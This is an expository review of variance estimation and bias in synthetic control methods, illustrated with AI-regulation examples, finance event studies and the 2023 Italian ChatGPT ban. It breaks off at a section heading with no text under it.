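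- If it is the donors' outcomes in the treated period, the variance is the shock variance times the sum of squared donor weights.
- If it is the treated unit's earlier outcomes, the variance is the shock variance times the sum of squared period weights.

If the shock variance is 1 and the two sums are 0.25 and 0.04, the same estimate has a standard error of 0.5 using the first sum and 0.2 using the second. In simulations based on real data, an interval built for one source of randomness often had the wrong coverage for another.

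Almeida, Athey and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Variances for Causal Panel Data Estimators*, calculate the standard error of the effect on one unit in one period in several ways and get very different results in well-known datasets. One method uses the placebo gaps of other units on the same date, and another uses the treated unit's own gaps at other dates. For West Germany in 1990, the year of reunification, the standard error is 0.037 using other countries and 0.003 using other years. For California in 1989, the standard error using other states is about three times as large as the one using other years.

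Almeida and colleagues recommend using other units when the noise varies over time, and other dates when it varies across units. Imbens and Viviano's argument gives another reason to use other units when a surge prompted the treatment. Those units faced the same surge, so their gaps, unlike the treated unit's gaps in calm years, show how much leftover loadings matter at that level of pressure.

In simulations by Almeida and colleagues, the standard errors calculated from other units and from other dates were both roughly right on average. In data modelled on California's, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.69, while the standard error averaged 0.65 using other units and 0.60 using other dates. But Almeida and colleagues picked the treated unit and date at random, so the simulations don't show how either method performs when a surge affects the treatment date.

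### Why more periods may not help

With one factor and equal weights on the treated units and periods, Imbens and Viviano's variance for synthetic control is:

*variance = (1/treated units) × [(average factor)² × loading variance + shock variance/treated periods]*

The average factor is the factor's mean over the periods after the treatment, minus its long-run mean. The loading variance covers only the leftover loadings.

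Suppose four countries pass a rule and the researcher follows them for 25 months. The shock variance is 1, the loading variance is 0.25, and pressure averages 2 after the rule. The variance of the estimate is (1/4) × (4 × 0.25 + 1/25) = 0.26, and the standard error is about 0.51. If the researcher holds the loadings fixed, only the shocks contribute to the variance, which falls to (1/4) × (1/25) = 0.01, and the standard error falls to 0.10.

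An interval based on 0.10 would contain the true effect only about 30 per cent of the time if the leftover loadings vary as assumed and are roughly normal. Following the countries for longer doesn't fix this:

| Treated units | Treated periods | Standard error, loadings random | Standard error, loadings fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 25 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
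| 100 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

New shocks each month cancel out over time. But a country that responds unusually strongly to competitive pressure does so every month, so its error persists while the pressure stays high and can be averaged out only by adding more treated countries. If the treatment date depends on the factors in an arbitrary way, the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the number of treated countries. If the factors are unrelated to the date, their average after treatment tends to its long-run mean, and the standard error shrinks with the square root of the product of the number of treated countries and the number of periods.

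More periods do help once the surge ends. If pressure averages 2 for 25 months and then 0 for another 75, its average over the 100 months is 0.5 and the standard error falls to 0.13. A study of a rule passed in a surge may become much more precise if the researcher waits for pressure to return to normal, as long as the effect doesn't change.

The researcher can estimate this variance from the treated countries themselves. Suppose their average gaps over the 25 months are −1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and +0.9 launches. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 1.07, which gives a standard error of 0.53. Shocks alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.2, so these countries must also differ in some more lasting way. Because there are only four countries, the interval should also use the *t*-distribution, which widens it to about 1.7 launches on either side of the estimate.

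The researcher doesn't know the size or sign of the mismatch in loadings, and treating it as a random draw is a way to make Imbens and Viviano's interval wide enough. Someone who prefers to condition on everything can object that each country's loading is a fact, and that the loadings it might have had are irrelevant to what its rule did. The interval doesn't remove the error caused by the mismatch, but it is more informative than one that leaves this error out, as long as the mismatch really is accidental.

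### The other two variances

For horizontal regression, units and periods change places:

*variance = (1/treated periods) × [(average loading)² × factor variance + shock variance/treated units]*

If the four countries have an average loading of 1.5 relative to the norm for all countries, and the factor variance is 1, the standard error is 0.32. With 100 countries instead of four, it falls only to 0.30, because an unusual month affects all of them. Increasing the number of months to 100 halves the standard error.

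For synthetic difference-in-differences, the researcher calculates one variance with the loadings fixed and another with the factors fixed, then uses the larger. Both variances include the same shock term, plus a term that depends on how well the weights match. If the weights leave a mismatch of 0.3 in average loadings and 0.5 in average pressure, the variance with the loadings fixed is 0.01 + (1/25) × 0.3² × 1 = 0.0136. With the factors fixed, it is 0.01 + (1/4) × 0.5² × 0.25 = 0.0256. The standard error is therefore √0.0256 = 0.16.

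That is less than a third of the 0.51 for synthetic control, even though synthetic difference-in-differences has to be valid in more situations. This is because its variance depends on how far pressure after the rule is from its level in the weighted earlier periods, and earlier surges can reduce that difference even when the later pressure is far from normal.

The theory assumes that at least one match succeeds, so using the larger variance makes the interval wide enough. If both fail, the bias is the product of the two mismatches, and neither variance includes it.

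### One treated country

With one treated country, the synthetic control formula gives a standard error of 1.02. But there is no average over treated units to make the error approximately normal, and more data from after the rule doesn't change that. Imbens and Viviano therefore use a version of the placebo test.

1. Put the treated country in a group with some untreated ones, and keep all other countries as donors.
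2. Estimate an effect for each country in the group by synthetic difference-in-differences. Use only the donors outside the group, with donor weights chosen for each country and the same period weights for all.
3. See where the treated country's estimate ranks in the group.

If the rule had no effect, all the estimates in a large panel have approximately the same distribution, given the actual path of the factors. The treated country is then equally likely to have any rank. This holds however the rule's date depends on competitive pressure, even if there is only one period after that date.

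Countries can differ in their chances of passing the rule, whereas the design-based placebo test requires equal chances. For example, a country with many AI developers may be more likely to regulate, provided that the donors can match every country in the group on this characteristic. The leftover loadings must be unrelated to which countries passed the rule and have the same distribution for every country in the group. The shocks must also be equally variable, so a small country with noisy data shouldn't be grouped with large ones.

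These conditions limit the size of the group. A p-value of 0.05 requires 20 countries in the group, including the treated one. That leaves 40 donors if the data cover 60 countries, but only 10 if they cover 30. A weighted average of those donors has to match each of the 20 countries. If the treated country responds more strongly to competition than every donor, no weighted average matches it and the test isn't valid.

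### When the same pressure decides who acts and when

Assuming that who is treated is independent of when treatment happens is a reasonable simplification for a state minimum wage, but much less reasonable when a government or laboratory is responding to pressure it faces.

Suppose each government regulates once the pressure on its own firms, which is its loading times the pressure index, reaches 2. A country with a loading of 2 acts when the index rises to 1, and countries with a loading of 1 act when it rises to 2. The level of the index determines which countries act, so we can now infer each country's exposure from the date it acts.

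If the donor weights don't match this loading, the mismatch no longer averages to zero. Suppose the loadings of the countries that act are on average 0.3 higher than those of their synthetic controls. With pressure at 2, the estimate is too high by 0.6 on average. With four treated countries, the standard error is 0.51 and the interval still contains the true effect about 78 per cent of the time, but with 100 treated countries, the standard error is 0.10 and the interval almost never contains it.

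A synthetic control avoids this bias if it matches the loading that triggered the rule, which requires donor countries that were equally exposed but did not regulate. If every country regulates once its exposure passes a strict threshold, no such donors exist. The comparison therefore depends on accidents that delay regulation in some countries, such as an election that holds up one parliament's bill but not another's.

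*Risk-Set Transported Synthetic Control with Difference-in-Differences Adjustment under Staggered Treatment Adoption* (2026) proposes a simulation that allows for such accidents. In each period, every unit that hasn't yet adopted the treatment has some chance of doing so, and that chance can depend on its hidden loadings. Suppose half the countries are highly exposed and have a 12 per cent chance of adopting each quarter, while the other half have a 5 per cent chance. Highly exposed countries then make up about 71 per cent of those that adopt in the first quarter but only 57 per cent of those that adopt in the ninth, because many of them have already adopted. Exposure and timing are still related, but some highly exposed countries remain available as donors for a while.

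For model releases, few laboratories can build a frontier model and they tend to respond to the same rivals, so it may be hard to find one that faced equal pressure to release but waited for an unrelated reason.

### The other assumptions

Averaging over the loadings a country might have had changes what the estimate means if the effect varies across countries, but not if it is the same everywhere. Suppose a rule reduces launches more in countries that respond strongly to competition. The average effect over those possible loadings then differs from the effect in the country as it is, which is presumably what a parliament wants to know.

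Effects that vary across countries also change what the researcher estimates for several countries together. If the effects in four countries are −2, −1, −1 and 0, their unweighted average is −1. But if matching the donors requires weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on the treated countries, the researcher is estimating a weighted average of −1.3. Imbens and Viviano advise choosing equal weights wherever the matching conditions allow. Varying effects spread out the countries' average gaps too, so the researcher can't tell from the four gaps in the earlier example whether differences in loadings or in effects caused the spread.

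The theory also treats the random part of each factor as an independent draw in every period, but competitive pressure is more persistent. If pressure were an independent draw with a variance of 1 each month, its average over 25 months would have a standard deviation of 0.2. If 90 per cent of each month's deviation carried over to the next, with the same overall variance, the standard deviation would be 0.7. The variance formula for synthetic control holds the factors fixed, so this persistence doesn't affect it. For horizontal regression, it would make the part of the standard error due to the factors about 3.5 times as large.

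Finally, the variance formulas leave out noise from the donors. The theory justifies this by limiting the weight on any one of *N* donors to about *N* to the power −2/3. For California's 38 donors, the limit is about 0.09, but Utah's weight is 0.334. The number of donors must also grow faster than the cube of the product of treated units and treated periods. In the example with four countries and 25 months, that product is 100 and its cube is a million.

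No study of national rules has close to a million donors. A researcher can instead account for the donors' noise by adding the sum of the squared donor weights to the 1/(number of treated units) term in the synthetic control formula. This raises the standard error from 0.51 to only 0.52 with 100 equally weighted donors, but to 0.71 with weights as concentrated as California's.

The paper's only numerical exercise compares the estimators' errors and doesn't test the intervals. It uses state earnings data and assigns a made-up treatment to two or three of 42 states. With three treated states, the root-mean-squared error was 0.020 for both synthetic control and synthetic difference-in-differences, and 0.026 for horizontal regression. The exercise covers every pair or trio of states, so it doesn't include selection on loadings or dates.

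### Treatment that depends on hidden traits and past outcomes

Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg replace the assumption about who is treated and when with one about what decision-makers know. They study many units, some of which are treated, all on the same date. A unit's chance of treatment may depend on its permanent unobserved traits, including its loadings, and on its past outcomes, including a shock in the month before treatment. Given these traits and past outcomes, treatment must be unrelated to what the unit's later outcome would have been without it. Every unit's chance of treatment must also be above zero and below one.

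This allows a firm to act because competition has hit it unusually hard, but not because it privately knows of a future shock, such as a key team leaving next month.

To measure uncertainty, they suggest drawing whole units at random, with replacement, and repeating the estimate many times. Each draw includes the unit's entire history, so the mix of loadings varies while the factors and the date stay fixed. This agrees with Imbens and Viviano's recommendation for synthetic control.

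The method needs a record from before the treatment that is informative about the hidden traits. Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg measure this with an effective number of periods:

*1/effective periods = smallest average squared error in predicting the expected untreated outcome from past data*

The prediction must be a linear combination of the data used to choose the weights. If units differ only in a fixed effect, every period gives new information about it. With eight earlier periods, a shock variance of 1 and a fixed-effect variance of 1, the effective number is 9, and each additional period adds 1.

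The result is much worse if a new force appears in the last period before the treatment and units respond to it differently, because only that period shows how each unit responds. With all variances equal to 1, the effective number of periods can't exceed 2, even with a century of data. A surge in competition that begins just before a rule causes the same problem.

Another variable can solve this problem if it measures the same trait throughout the record. For example, a monthly count of firms training their own models might show how exposed each country is to competition before a surge makes that exposure matter. In Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg's example, matching on both such a variable and past outcomes makes the effective number of periods grow with the length of the record again.

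*Synthetic Control under Out-of-Span Common Shocks* (Spruk, 2026) finds this problem in estimates of the cost of the 2012 sanctions on Iran. Before the sanctions, the oil price had risen along with incomes in most emerging economies, so it was hard to separate Iran's dependence on oil from its underlying growth. After 2014 the price fell by more than half. Synthetic Iran closely matched Iran's income path before the sanctions, but its oil revenue as a share of GDP was 15.5 percentage points lower. Iran's oil revenue averaged 23 per cent of GDP and no donor's was above 17 per cent, so no weighted average of donors could match it.

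Spruk finds that the estimated loss of about 12 per cent of output in 2012–15 remains after every adjustment for oil. The standard method also estimates a lasting loss of about 8 per cent after 2015, but any adjustment for oil removes it. Donors that closely match a country's past outcomes may be just as poor a guide to its exposure to a new wave of AI competition.

Spruk also proposes a warning sign called leverage, which measures how unusual the factors are after treatment compared with before. With one factor, leverage is the factor's size in a period after treatment divided by its typical size (root mean square) before treatment. The bias can't exceed leverage times the part of the pre-treatment mismatch that isn't noise. In the Iranian data, leverage passed 3.5, which Spruk treats as high, in 2012 and reached 31 by 2024, so even a tiny pre-treatment mismatch could have caused a large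 bias.

### How many units the alternative needs

In Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg's theory, the bias is at most of order one divided by the effective number of periods, and the noise is of order one divided by the square root of the number of treated units. The usual confidence intervals work only if the bias is much smaller than the noise, so the effective number of periods must be well above the square root of the number of treated units.

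The number of earlier periods also can't be too large. When the researcher matches on the outcome in every earlier period, there must be far fewer periods than treated units, because each period adds a quantity to match. With 100 treated forums out of 1,000, the record should be well over 10 periods but well under 100. These limits aren't exact, because the theory describes growing samples, but no record length would satisfy them in a study of one country. The method could suit a study of hundreds of occupations or firms if the treatment didn't affect the untreated ones.

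The simulations use 400 units, eight periods before the treatment and five after it. In the first design, shocks fade over time, and units are more likely to get the treatment after good shocks in the two periods before it. Nominal 95 per cent intervals from difference-in-differences contained the true effect 19 per cent of the time in the first treated period and 1 per cent in the last. Synthetic control intervals contained it 93 to 95 per cent of the time. In the second design, shocks never fade, and both methods were nearly unbiased.

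In the third design, shocks fade in half the units and are permanent in the other half. Here synthetic control was about as biased as difference-in-differences, and noisier. To see where the bias comes from, suppose two forums each had 10 more posts than usual last month. If half of a shock fades each month on the first forum and none on the second, the first should have 5 extra posts this month and the second 10. Matching on recent posts treats them as equally good comparisons. If most treated forums are like the second and most donors are like the first, the counterfactual is too low.

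Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg suggest adding a measure of each unit's persistence to the data used for matching. As a check, they also suggest comparing how strongly outcomes in consecutive periods are correlated for the treated units and for the weighted donors. In the third design, the average difference between these correlations was a quarter of its standard deviation with 400 units and eight earlier periods, but about two standard deviations with 6,000 units and 24 earlier periods. A small study could therefore easily pass this check and still have the problem.

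A placebo test on earlier dates can also fail when the actual estimate is good. In the first design, synthetic control estimated the real effect well, but when the researchers moved the treatment date back two periods, it found a false positive effect in at least 95 per cent of simulations. This happened because the treated units had been selected partly for good shocks in those two periods. The same could happen in a study of forums that banned AI-generated answers after a month of unusually heavy posting, so a gap just before the ban wouldn't prove that the later estimate was wrong.

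Selection on past outcomes also limits what the method can estimate when units adopt at different times. Suppose some states pass an AI law this year and others may follow next year. States without a law this year can be a fair comparison for this year's effect. Estimating next year's effect requires states that still have no law then, and these may be the ones where complaints about AI stayed low. Arkhangelsky and Hirshberg therefore recommend using synthetic control only for the immediate effect in such cases. Estimating later effects requires a series of one-period comparisons, and they leave extending this to hidden traits for future work.

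## Evidence from finance and simulations on non-random timing

Stock markets are a good place to measure how much non-random timing distorts synthetic control estimates. Share prices are recorded daily, and thousands of untreated firms can serve as donors. The most important factor, the overall market return, is also published, whereas there is no published measure of competitive pressure among AI developers.

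Financial economists usually estimate how strongly a firm's returns follow a few chosen factors (its loadings), use those loadings to predict its return around an event, and call the difference between the actual and predicted returns the abnormal return. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that when the researcher leaves out a factor that matters, the abnormal return includes an error equal to the firm's loading on that factor times the factor's value on the day.

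### Selecting firms and dates in a simulation

Each of their simulated panels has 500 firms. Returns depend on the market and on a size factor, which is the difference in returns between small and large companies. Factor values are drawn from American data for 1926 to 2022. Firms' loadings on both factors average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 10 per cent of the firms get a treatment that raises their return by 3 percentage points on one day, after 239 days without it.

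In some versions, firms with low loadings on the size factor are more likely to be treated, and in others, treatment is more likely on days when the size factor is high. The table gives the average error on the treatment day, in percentage points, over 50 runs of each version.

| What is selected | Difference in means | Market factor only | Both factors | Generalized synthetic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
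| Neither | 0.01 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Firms | 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Dates | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | −0.52 | 2.26 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

When only the date is selected, the model with the market factor alone estimates an effect of 5.7 points instead of the true 3. A plain comparison of treated and untreated firms avoids this error because both groups have the same average loading on the size factor, so the factor cancels. When firms are selected too, selection lowers the treated firms' average loading by about 0.2. The size factor averages about 2.7 on the selected days, so the product formula predicts an error of −0.54, close to the −0.52 in the simulation.

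The small average errors in the second row could mislead someone studying a single event. If the treated firms' loading on the size factor is 0.2 too low and that factor rises by 2 points on the event day, the difference in means is off by −0.4. Such errors cancel over many random dates, but they can't cancel in a study of one AI rule, which has only one date.

The paper's column labelled coverage appears to report the share of tests that reject a zero effect, rather than the share of intervals that contain the true effect. It shows 100 per cent for the market-only model even when the average error is 2.71 points. If so, that model would show an effect on 40 to 46 per cent of the days without one, compared with 3 to 5 per cent for generalized synthetic control. The rate is 44 per cent even when firms and dates are both random. The omitted factor moves all the treated firms together, and the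 standard error probably reflects only the differences among them.

Generalized synthetic control does about as well as the correct model here, but the conditions suit it. The simulation has about 450 donors, only two factors, constant loadings, and a size factor that moved every day before the treatment. It doesn't include ordinary synthetic control, and it provides little evidence about a country with a dozen donors and an unprecedented surge.

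### Political connections in the 2008 crisis

Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu then re-examine an event from the financial crisis. On the afternoon of 21 November 2008, news leaked that Barack Obama would nominate Timothy Geithner, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as Treasury Secretary. Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2016 that financial firms connected to Geithner gained far more than others over the following days. But the whole market was very volatile at the time. The S&P 500 share index rose 6.5 per cent on 24 November and fell 8.4 per cent on 1 December.

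The table gives the estimated effect for firms connected to Geithner through his meeting schedule, in percentage points per trading day, averaged over 11 days.

| Estimator | Financial firms as donors | All listed firms as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Three-factor model | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Synthetic control | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | 1.8 | 0.9 |
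| Generalized synthetic control | 1.2 | 0.1 |

All the estimates in the first column are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. In the second column, the difference in means and the three-factor model still give significant effects, but the three synthetic methods don't.

Much of the original gap came from a mismatch in loadings. The connected firms had an average market loading of 1.43, compared with 0.83 for the other financial firms. On 24 November, that difference alone would have accounted for 0.60 × 6.5 = 3.9 of the 8.4 points by which the connected firms led. Difference-in-differences also gives a significant loss of 0.6 points a day for connected firms over the 30 trading days before the leak, when there was no news to cause one. Firms with high market loadings fall further in a falling market and rise further in a recovery, so the same mismatch can create a false loss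 and then a false gain.

It is less clear that the true effect was zero. With financial firms as donors, the synthetic control already has a market loading of 1.33, and widening the pool raises this only to 1.38. Even on 24 November, that improvement accounts for only 0.3 points, so it can't explain why the average estimate falls from 1.6 to 0.4. The wider pool may match some other factor better, or it may give weight to non-financial firms that did not share in a recovery specific to banks. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu prefer the wider pool unless banks have their own factor that other shares can't reproduce, but such a factor is quite plausible during a banking crisis.

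The wider pool's estimates are also imprecise. The synthetic control estimate has a standard error of 0.7, which gives a 95 per cent interval from about −1.0 to 1.8 points a day. The evidence against an effect of the original size is strong, but an effect of 1 point a day would still fit the data.

### When the choice of model stops mattering

Additions to the S&P 500 are a more favourable case because their announcement dates are close to random with respect to the market. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu find that market returns on those dates look like returns on other days in every decade from the 1980s. Estimates of the average effect on the announcement day are therefore nearly the same whatever the method. For the 1990s, a difference in means gives 4.6 per cent and generalized synthetic control gives 4.8 per cent. For the 2010s, they give 1.1 and 0.9 per cent.

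In the months before the announcement, firms that later joined the index gained 0.13 per cent a day, compared with 0.03 per cent for the index itself, a gap of about 10 percentage points over 100 trading days. This gap almost disappears when the comparison is a synthetic control chosen from earlier months, which suggests that it reflects the firms' different exposures to the factors rather than investors buying shares they expected the index to add.

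The one-factor model, the three-factor model and generalized synthetic control also remove the drift, but only if they include an intercept, which carries forward gains that the factors don't explain. Firms join the index partly because their prices have risen, so selection on past luck could have lifted returns both in the months used for fitting and in those that followed. An intercept would remove that drift even if no factor caused it. Ordinary synthetic control has no intercept, so its success is better evidence that factors explain the drift.

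### Mergers over the long run

Random dates no longer prevent bias when the researcher follows firms for years. Suppose the comparison portfolio's market loading is 0.1 higher than that of the acquiring firms. If the market earns an average of 6 per cent a year more than a safe investment, the estimated effect is too low by 1.8 percentage points after three years. Averaging over thousands of dates doesn't remove this error, because the market's average return isn't zero. The error is almost half the size of a well-known estimate of the three-year effect of mergers on acquiring firms, which is −4 per cent.

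Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu study 14,847 mergers announced on 6,625 dates. Over the three days around the announcement, estimates from subtracting the market return and from generalized synthetic control differ by about 0.1 points for most groups of deals. Over the following year, the methods' estimates differ widely.

Acquirers had been gaining 0.14 per cent a day before their mergers, and within 30 days of the announcement their returns fell to about the market's. The one-factor and three-factor models attribute 0.08 points of the earlier daily gain to an intercept, which adds 20 points to the counterfactual when projected over 250 trading days. If that run of success was going to end anyway, this projection makes the merger look disastrous. Synthetic control isn't clearly better. Its portfolio gained 0.19 per cent a day before the merger, and an excess of 0.05 points a day would add about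 12 points over a year.

Compounding can cause another error. A share that rises 10 per cent and then falls 10 per cent ends at 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 of its starting price, although its average return is zero. A diversified portfolio with the same average return but smaller swings loses less, so the event appears to have hurt the share. A synthetic control is also an average and usually fluctuates less than the treated unit, so the same error could affect studies of AI firms that compare compounded returns.

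The last application has a benchmark that doesn't rely on a factor model. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu follow Malmendier and colleagues (2018) in studying long contests in which several firms bid for the same target, using the losers to estimate what would have happened to the winners. Winners and losers had similar market loadings before the contest (1.15 and 1.11), though they differed more on a factor that separates cheap shares from expensive ones.

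The winners' returns decline slightly relative to the losers' over the three years after the merger. The factor models chosen in advance show large and continuing losses. Synthetic control also shows much larger declines than this benchmark, and only generalized synthetic control comes close to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that these results only weakly support synthetic methods, and that finding a natural comparison group is far better for estimating long-run effects.

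The benchmark could be wrong too, because losing a year-long contest may change the loser. Still, the result suggests that a method that removes a suspicious effect in one dataset may not find the right effect in another. For AI rules, the nearest equivalent would be to compare countries that passed a bill with countries that narrowly rejected a similar one.

### One treated unit and few donors

The simulations in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, from October 2026, are closer to a study of one national rule. They have one treated unit, 14 donors, 11 periods before the treatment and 10 after it, with one period left out in between. The treated unit starts well below every donor. There are four main designs:

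- The treated unit's growth follows the same distribution as the donors'.
- It grows 1.5 points a year more slowly than the slowest donor.
- Its shocks are larger and fade slowly, with 85 per cent carrying over to the next period.
- It suffers a large shock of its own in the five periods before treatment.

The true effect is −0.30 on a logarithmic scale, a fall of about 26 per cent. The table shows how often each method's intervals miss this value in 1,000 runs of each design, which should be 5 per cent of the time. Because a constant effect only shifts the interval, this is effectively also how often each method would wrongly reject a zero effect if the treatment did nothing.

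| Method | Similar growth | Slow growth | Persistent shocks | Earlier shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error | 71% | 100% | 79% | 93% |
| Placebo test over units | 7% | 69% | 35% | 61% |
| Conformal test | 6% | 59% | 3% | 4% |
| Conformal test with a trend | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Three-block t-test | 11% | 64% | 19% | 45% |
| Prediction interval | 1% | 0% | 15% | 60% |
| Proposed interval | 5% | 5% | 23% | 1% |

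The usual standard error fails badly even in the easiest design. It measures noise over the same 11 periods used to fit the weights, and with 14 donors the weights fit much of that noise. It also does not account for drift in the gap. The t-test by Chernozhukov and colleagues fits the weights while leaving out one block of periods at a time, but its theory requires much longer records.

Some methods produce few false findings because they detect few effects of any kind, including real ones. In the first design, the conformal test detects the real effect 42 per cent of the time with a trend and 31 per cent without one. The prediction interval of Cattaneo and colleagues detects it 99 per cent of the time, and the proposed interval 95 per cent. For a short record with moderate drift, the Cattaneo interval looks like the strongest existing method.

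### The proposed interval

The new interval uses separate periods for fitting the weights and for measuring the error. In the simulations, the steps are:

1. Fit the donor weights, with an intercept, to the first five periods.
2. Measure the gap between the treated unit and its synthetic control in the next six, and fit a straight line to it.
3. Extend the line past the treatment date. The estimated effect is the average later gap minus the average of the line over the same periods.
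4. Add a margin on each side:

*margin = largest bias allowed + critical value × standard error*

If the gap had been falling by 0.1 launches a month before a rule, this method expects it to keep falling at that rate and counts only a further fall as an effect. The extrapolation is costly. The standard error is the noise in one period's gap multiplied by:

*√(1/later periods + 1/validation periods + distance²/spread)*

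The line is fitted to the six validation periods. The distance between their midpoint and that of the later periods is 9. The spread, which is the sum of the validation periods' squared distances from their own midpoint, is 17.5. The multiplier is therefore √(0.10 + 0.17 + 4.63) = 2.2. Without the line, the multiplier would be 0.5, but the estimate would be wrong whenever the gap was drifting.

The paper proves that the interval is valid even in small samples if the shocks are normal, equally variable and unrelated over time, and the bias stays within the allowed limit. In the third design the shocks are persistent, and therefore related over time, which is why the error rate rises to 23 per cent.

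In further simulations, the straight-line interval is wrong 23 per cent of the time when the treated unit's path bends about as much as the donors' paths, and 77 per cent when it bends more than any of them. These rates fall to 1 and 20 per cent if the interval allows for as much bending as the most curved placebo gap.

The paper recommends reporting how much bending would be enough to bring zero into the interval. In its re-analysis of California's tobacco programme, which leaves out the original predictors, the straight-line interval runs from −15.1 to −1.0 packs a year. But the gaps for 34 of the 38 placebo states bend more than enough to bring zero into that interval. For West Germany after reunification, none of the 16 placebo gaps bends enough to bring zero into the interval, though one does if the researcher leaves out 1990, when monetary union may already have affected output.

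A surge that begins with the rule is a harder problem because it can shift the gap suddenly. The interval has a separate allowance for such a jump, but earlier data can't show how large the allowance should be, since a jump looks exactly like a constant effect. If a surge adds 0.6 launches to the gap, as in the earlier examples, the allowance has to widen the interval by at least 0.6 on each side. None of the simulations tests this, because they all fix the treatment date.

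### The wage exercise and a suspicious loser

In their exercise with state earnings, Imbens and Viviano assign an imaginary treatment to every pair or trio of 42 states, with 30 periods before it and 10 after. The table gives root-mean-squared errors for the three estimators already compared and a fourth based on principal components.

| Estimator | Two treated states | Three treated states |
|---|---|---|
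| Synthetic control | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | 0.025 | 0.020 |
| Horizontal regression | 0.031 | 0.026 |
| Principal components | 0.674 | 0.674 |

The last method estimates the factors from the untreated states, then regresses each treated state's outcomes on them. Imbens and Viviano cite its very large error as evidence for synthetic control over factor models, but the set-up probably puts it at a disadvantage. Averaging over three states instead of two should reduce independent errors by a factor of √(2/3), or 0.82, and the errors in the first three rows fall by about that much. The error for principal components doesn't change, so it must come mainly from a bias that all the states share.

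A missing intercept could cause such a bias, because without an intercept the regression might not reproduce the general level of earnings. Imbens and Viviano don't mention an intercept for this method, although they include one in the others. If the earnings are in logarithms, the error of 0.674 is also several times the 0.105 that Bottmer and colleagues found in similar data for a plain difference in means, which doesn't use past data. The method deserves another test with an intercept, especially since generalized synthetic control, which also estimates factors from untreated units, did so well in the finance simulation.

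Since the exercise selects neither states nor dates, its ranking tells us nothing about which estimator is best when a surge determines the date.

### What bears on the three views

People who treat only shocks as random argue that selected dates distort estimates through poor matches, not because the researcher holds the factors fixed. The finance simulation supports this view on bias, since choosing extreme days does not bias an estimator that recovers the loadings. The remaining dispute is whether a particular study can recover them. A study with hundreds of firms and 239 days often can, but with 14 donors and 11 periods the usual standard error was wrong most of the time.

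The October 2026 simulations show that treating the choice of unit as random depends heavily on the treated unit being like its donors. When its growth is similar to theirs, the placebo test's error rate is 7 per cent, almost exactly the 1/15 expected if each unit were equally likely to be treated. When it grows more slowly than every donor, the error rate is 69 per cent. A country that passes an AI rule because its industry is unlike any other may be closer to the second case.

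We can learn much less from this evidence about Imbens and Viviano's view. When the finance simulation selects both firms and dates, it selects them separately, as their theory assumes. A firm's exposure to the factor therefore doesn't determine when it acts, whereas a laboratory's would if it released a model once a rival's success threatened it enough. None of these studies tests Imbens and Viviano's intervals, so they can't show whether treating leftover loadings as random gives the right margin of error. A direct test could simulate the adoption described in the previous section, where more exposed countries tend to act sooner, and count how often each interval contains the true effect.

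## Studies of AI rules and bans

Researchers studying a real AI rule have to work out from its history why it was adopted when it was and what else changed at the time. In a simulation, the designers know the true effect and decide how the treatment comes about. The real cases studied so far range from a ban that came without warning to a limit that an organisation adopted because the outcome being studied was rising.

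### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for four days after discovering a bug that let some users see other people's chat histories and personal details. Italy's data protection authority decided the company had broken privacy law, and on 31 March OpenAI blocked access from Italian internet addresses. It restored access on 28 April, after adding age checks and letting users object to the use of their data for training.

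Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues argue in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that economic conditions did not determine the timing of the ban. The regulator was enforcing privacy law, not responding to productivity gains or to lobbying by threatened professions, and no press article had warned of a ban. Among the AI rules researchers have studied, this is the most convincing case of a date unrelated to the economy. However, the argument works only for outcomes such as share prices or computer programming, and not for trust in chatbots, which the data leak could have reduced without any ban.

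Other events still happened in the same weeks. OpenAI had released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March, and Easter fell on 9 April. European bank shares were unstable, so Bertomeu and colleagues leave financial firms out of their main analysis. Other countries experienced all of these events, so a good comparison can remove most of their effect.

Bertomeu and colleagues compare 228 Italian firms with 228 similar firms elsewhere in the EU and in the UK. They class firms in information and professional services as highly exposed to generative AI. During the ban, the highly exposed Italian firms lost about 9 per cent of their value relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for the same difference among the matched firms.

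Lost output can't explain a fall of this size. A firm whose shares cost 20 times its annual profit is worth 240 months of profit, so earning nothing for a month would lower its value by about 0.4 per cent. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban left investors worried about lasting regulation, which is possible. But bad news about Italian technology and consultancy shares could also explain the fall. The paper's standard errors don't allow for such news because they treat each firm's unexplained return as independent, whereas the news would affect the exposed firms together.

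As a check, the paper looks at August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. Exposed firms did not underperform then, so they don't seem to react more strongly to all bad news about Italy. But one date can't show how often a 9 per cent gap appears by chance. Repeating the estimate for many earlier four-week periods would give a better idea.

Spillovers probably make the estimated effect too small. French, Spanish and German authorities announced their own investigations of ChatGPT between 11 and 24 April, and if investors feared bans there too, the matched firms also lost value. The estimate for share prices is similar when only British firms serve as the comparison.

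A comparison of financial analysts who covered the same Italian firms is more convincing, because news about a firm can't easily explain differences between its analysts. Analysts based in Italy became about 11 per cent less likely to issue a forecast than those abroad. In a later paper, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues use detectors of AI-written text and find that Italian analysts did use less AI during the ban.

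### Getting round the ban

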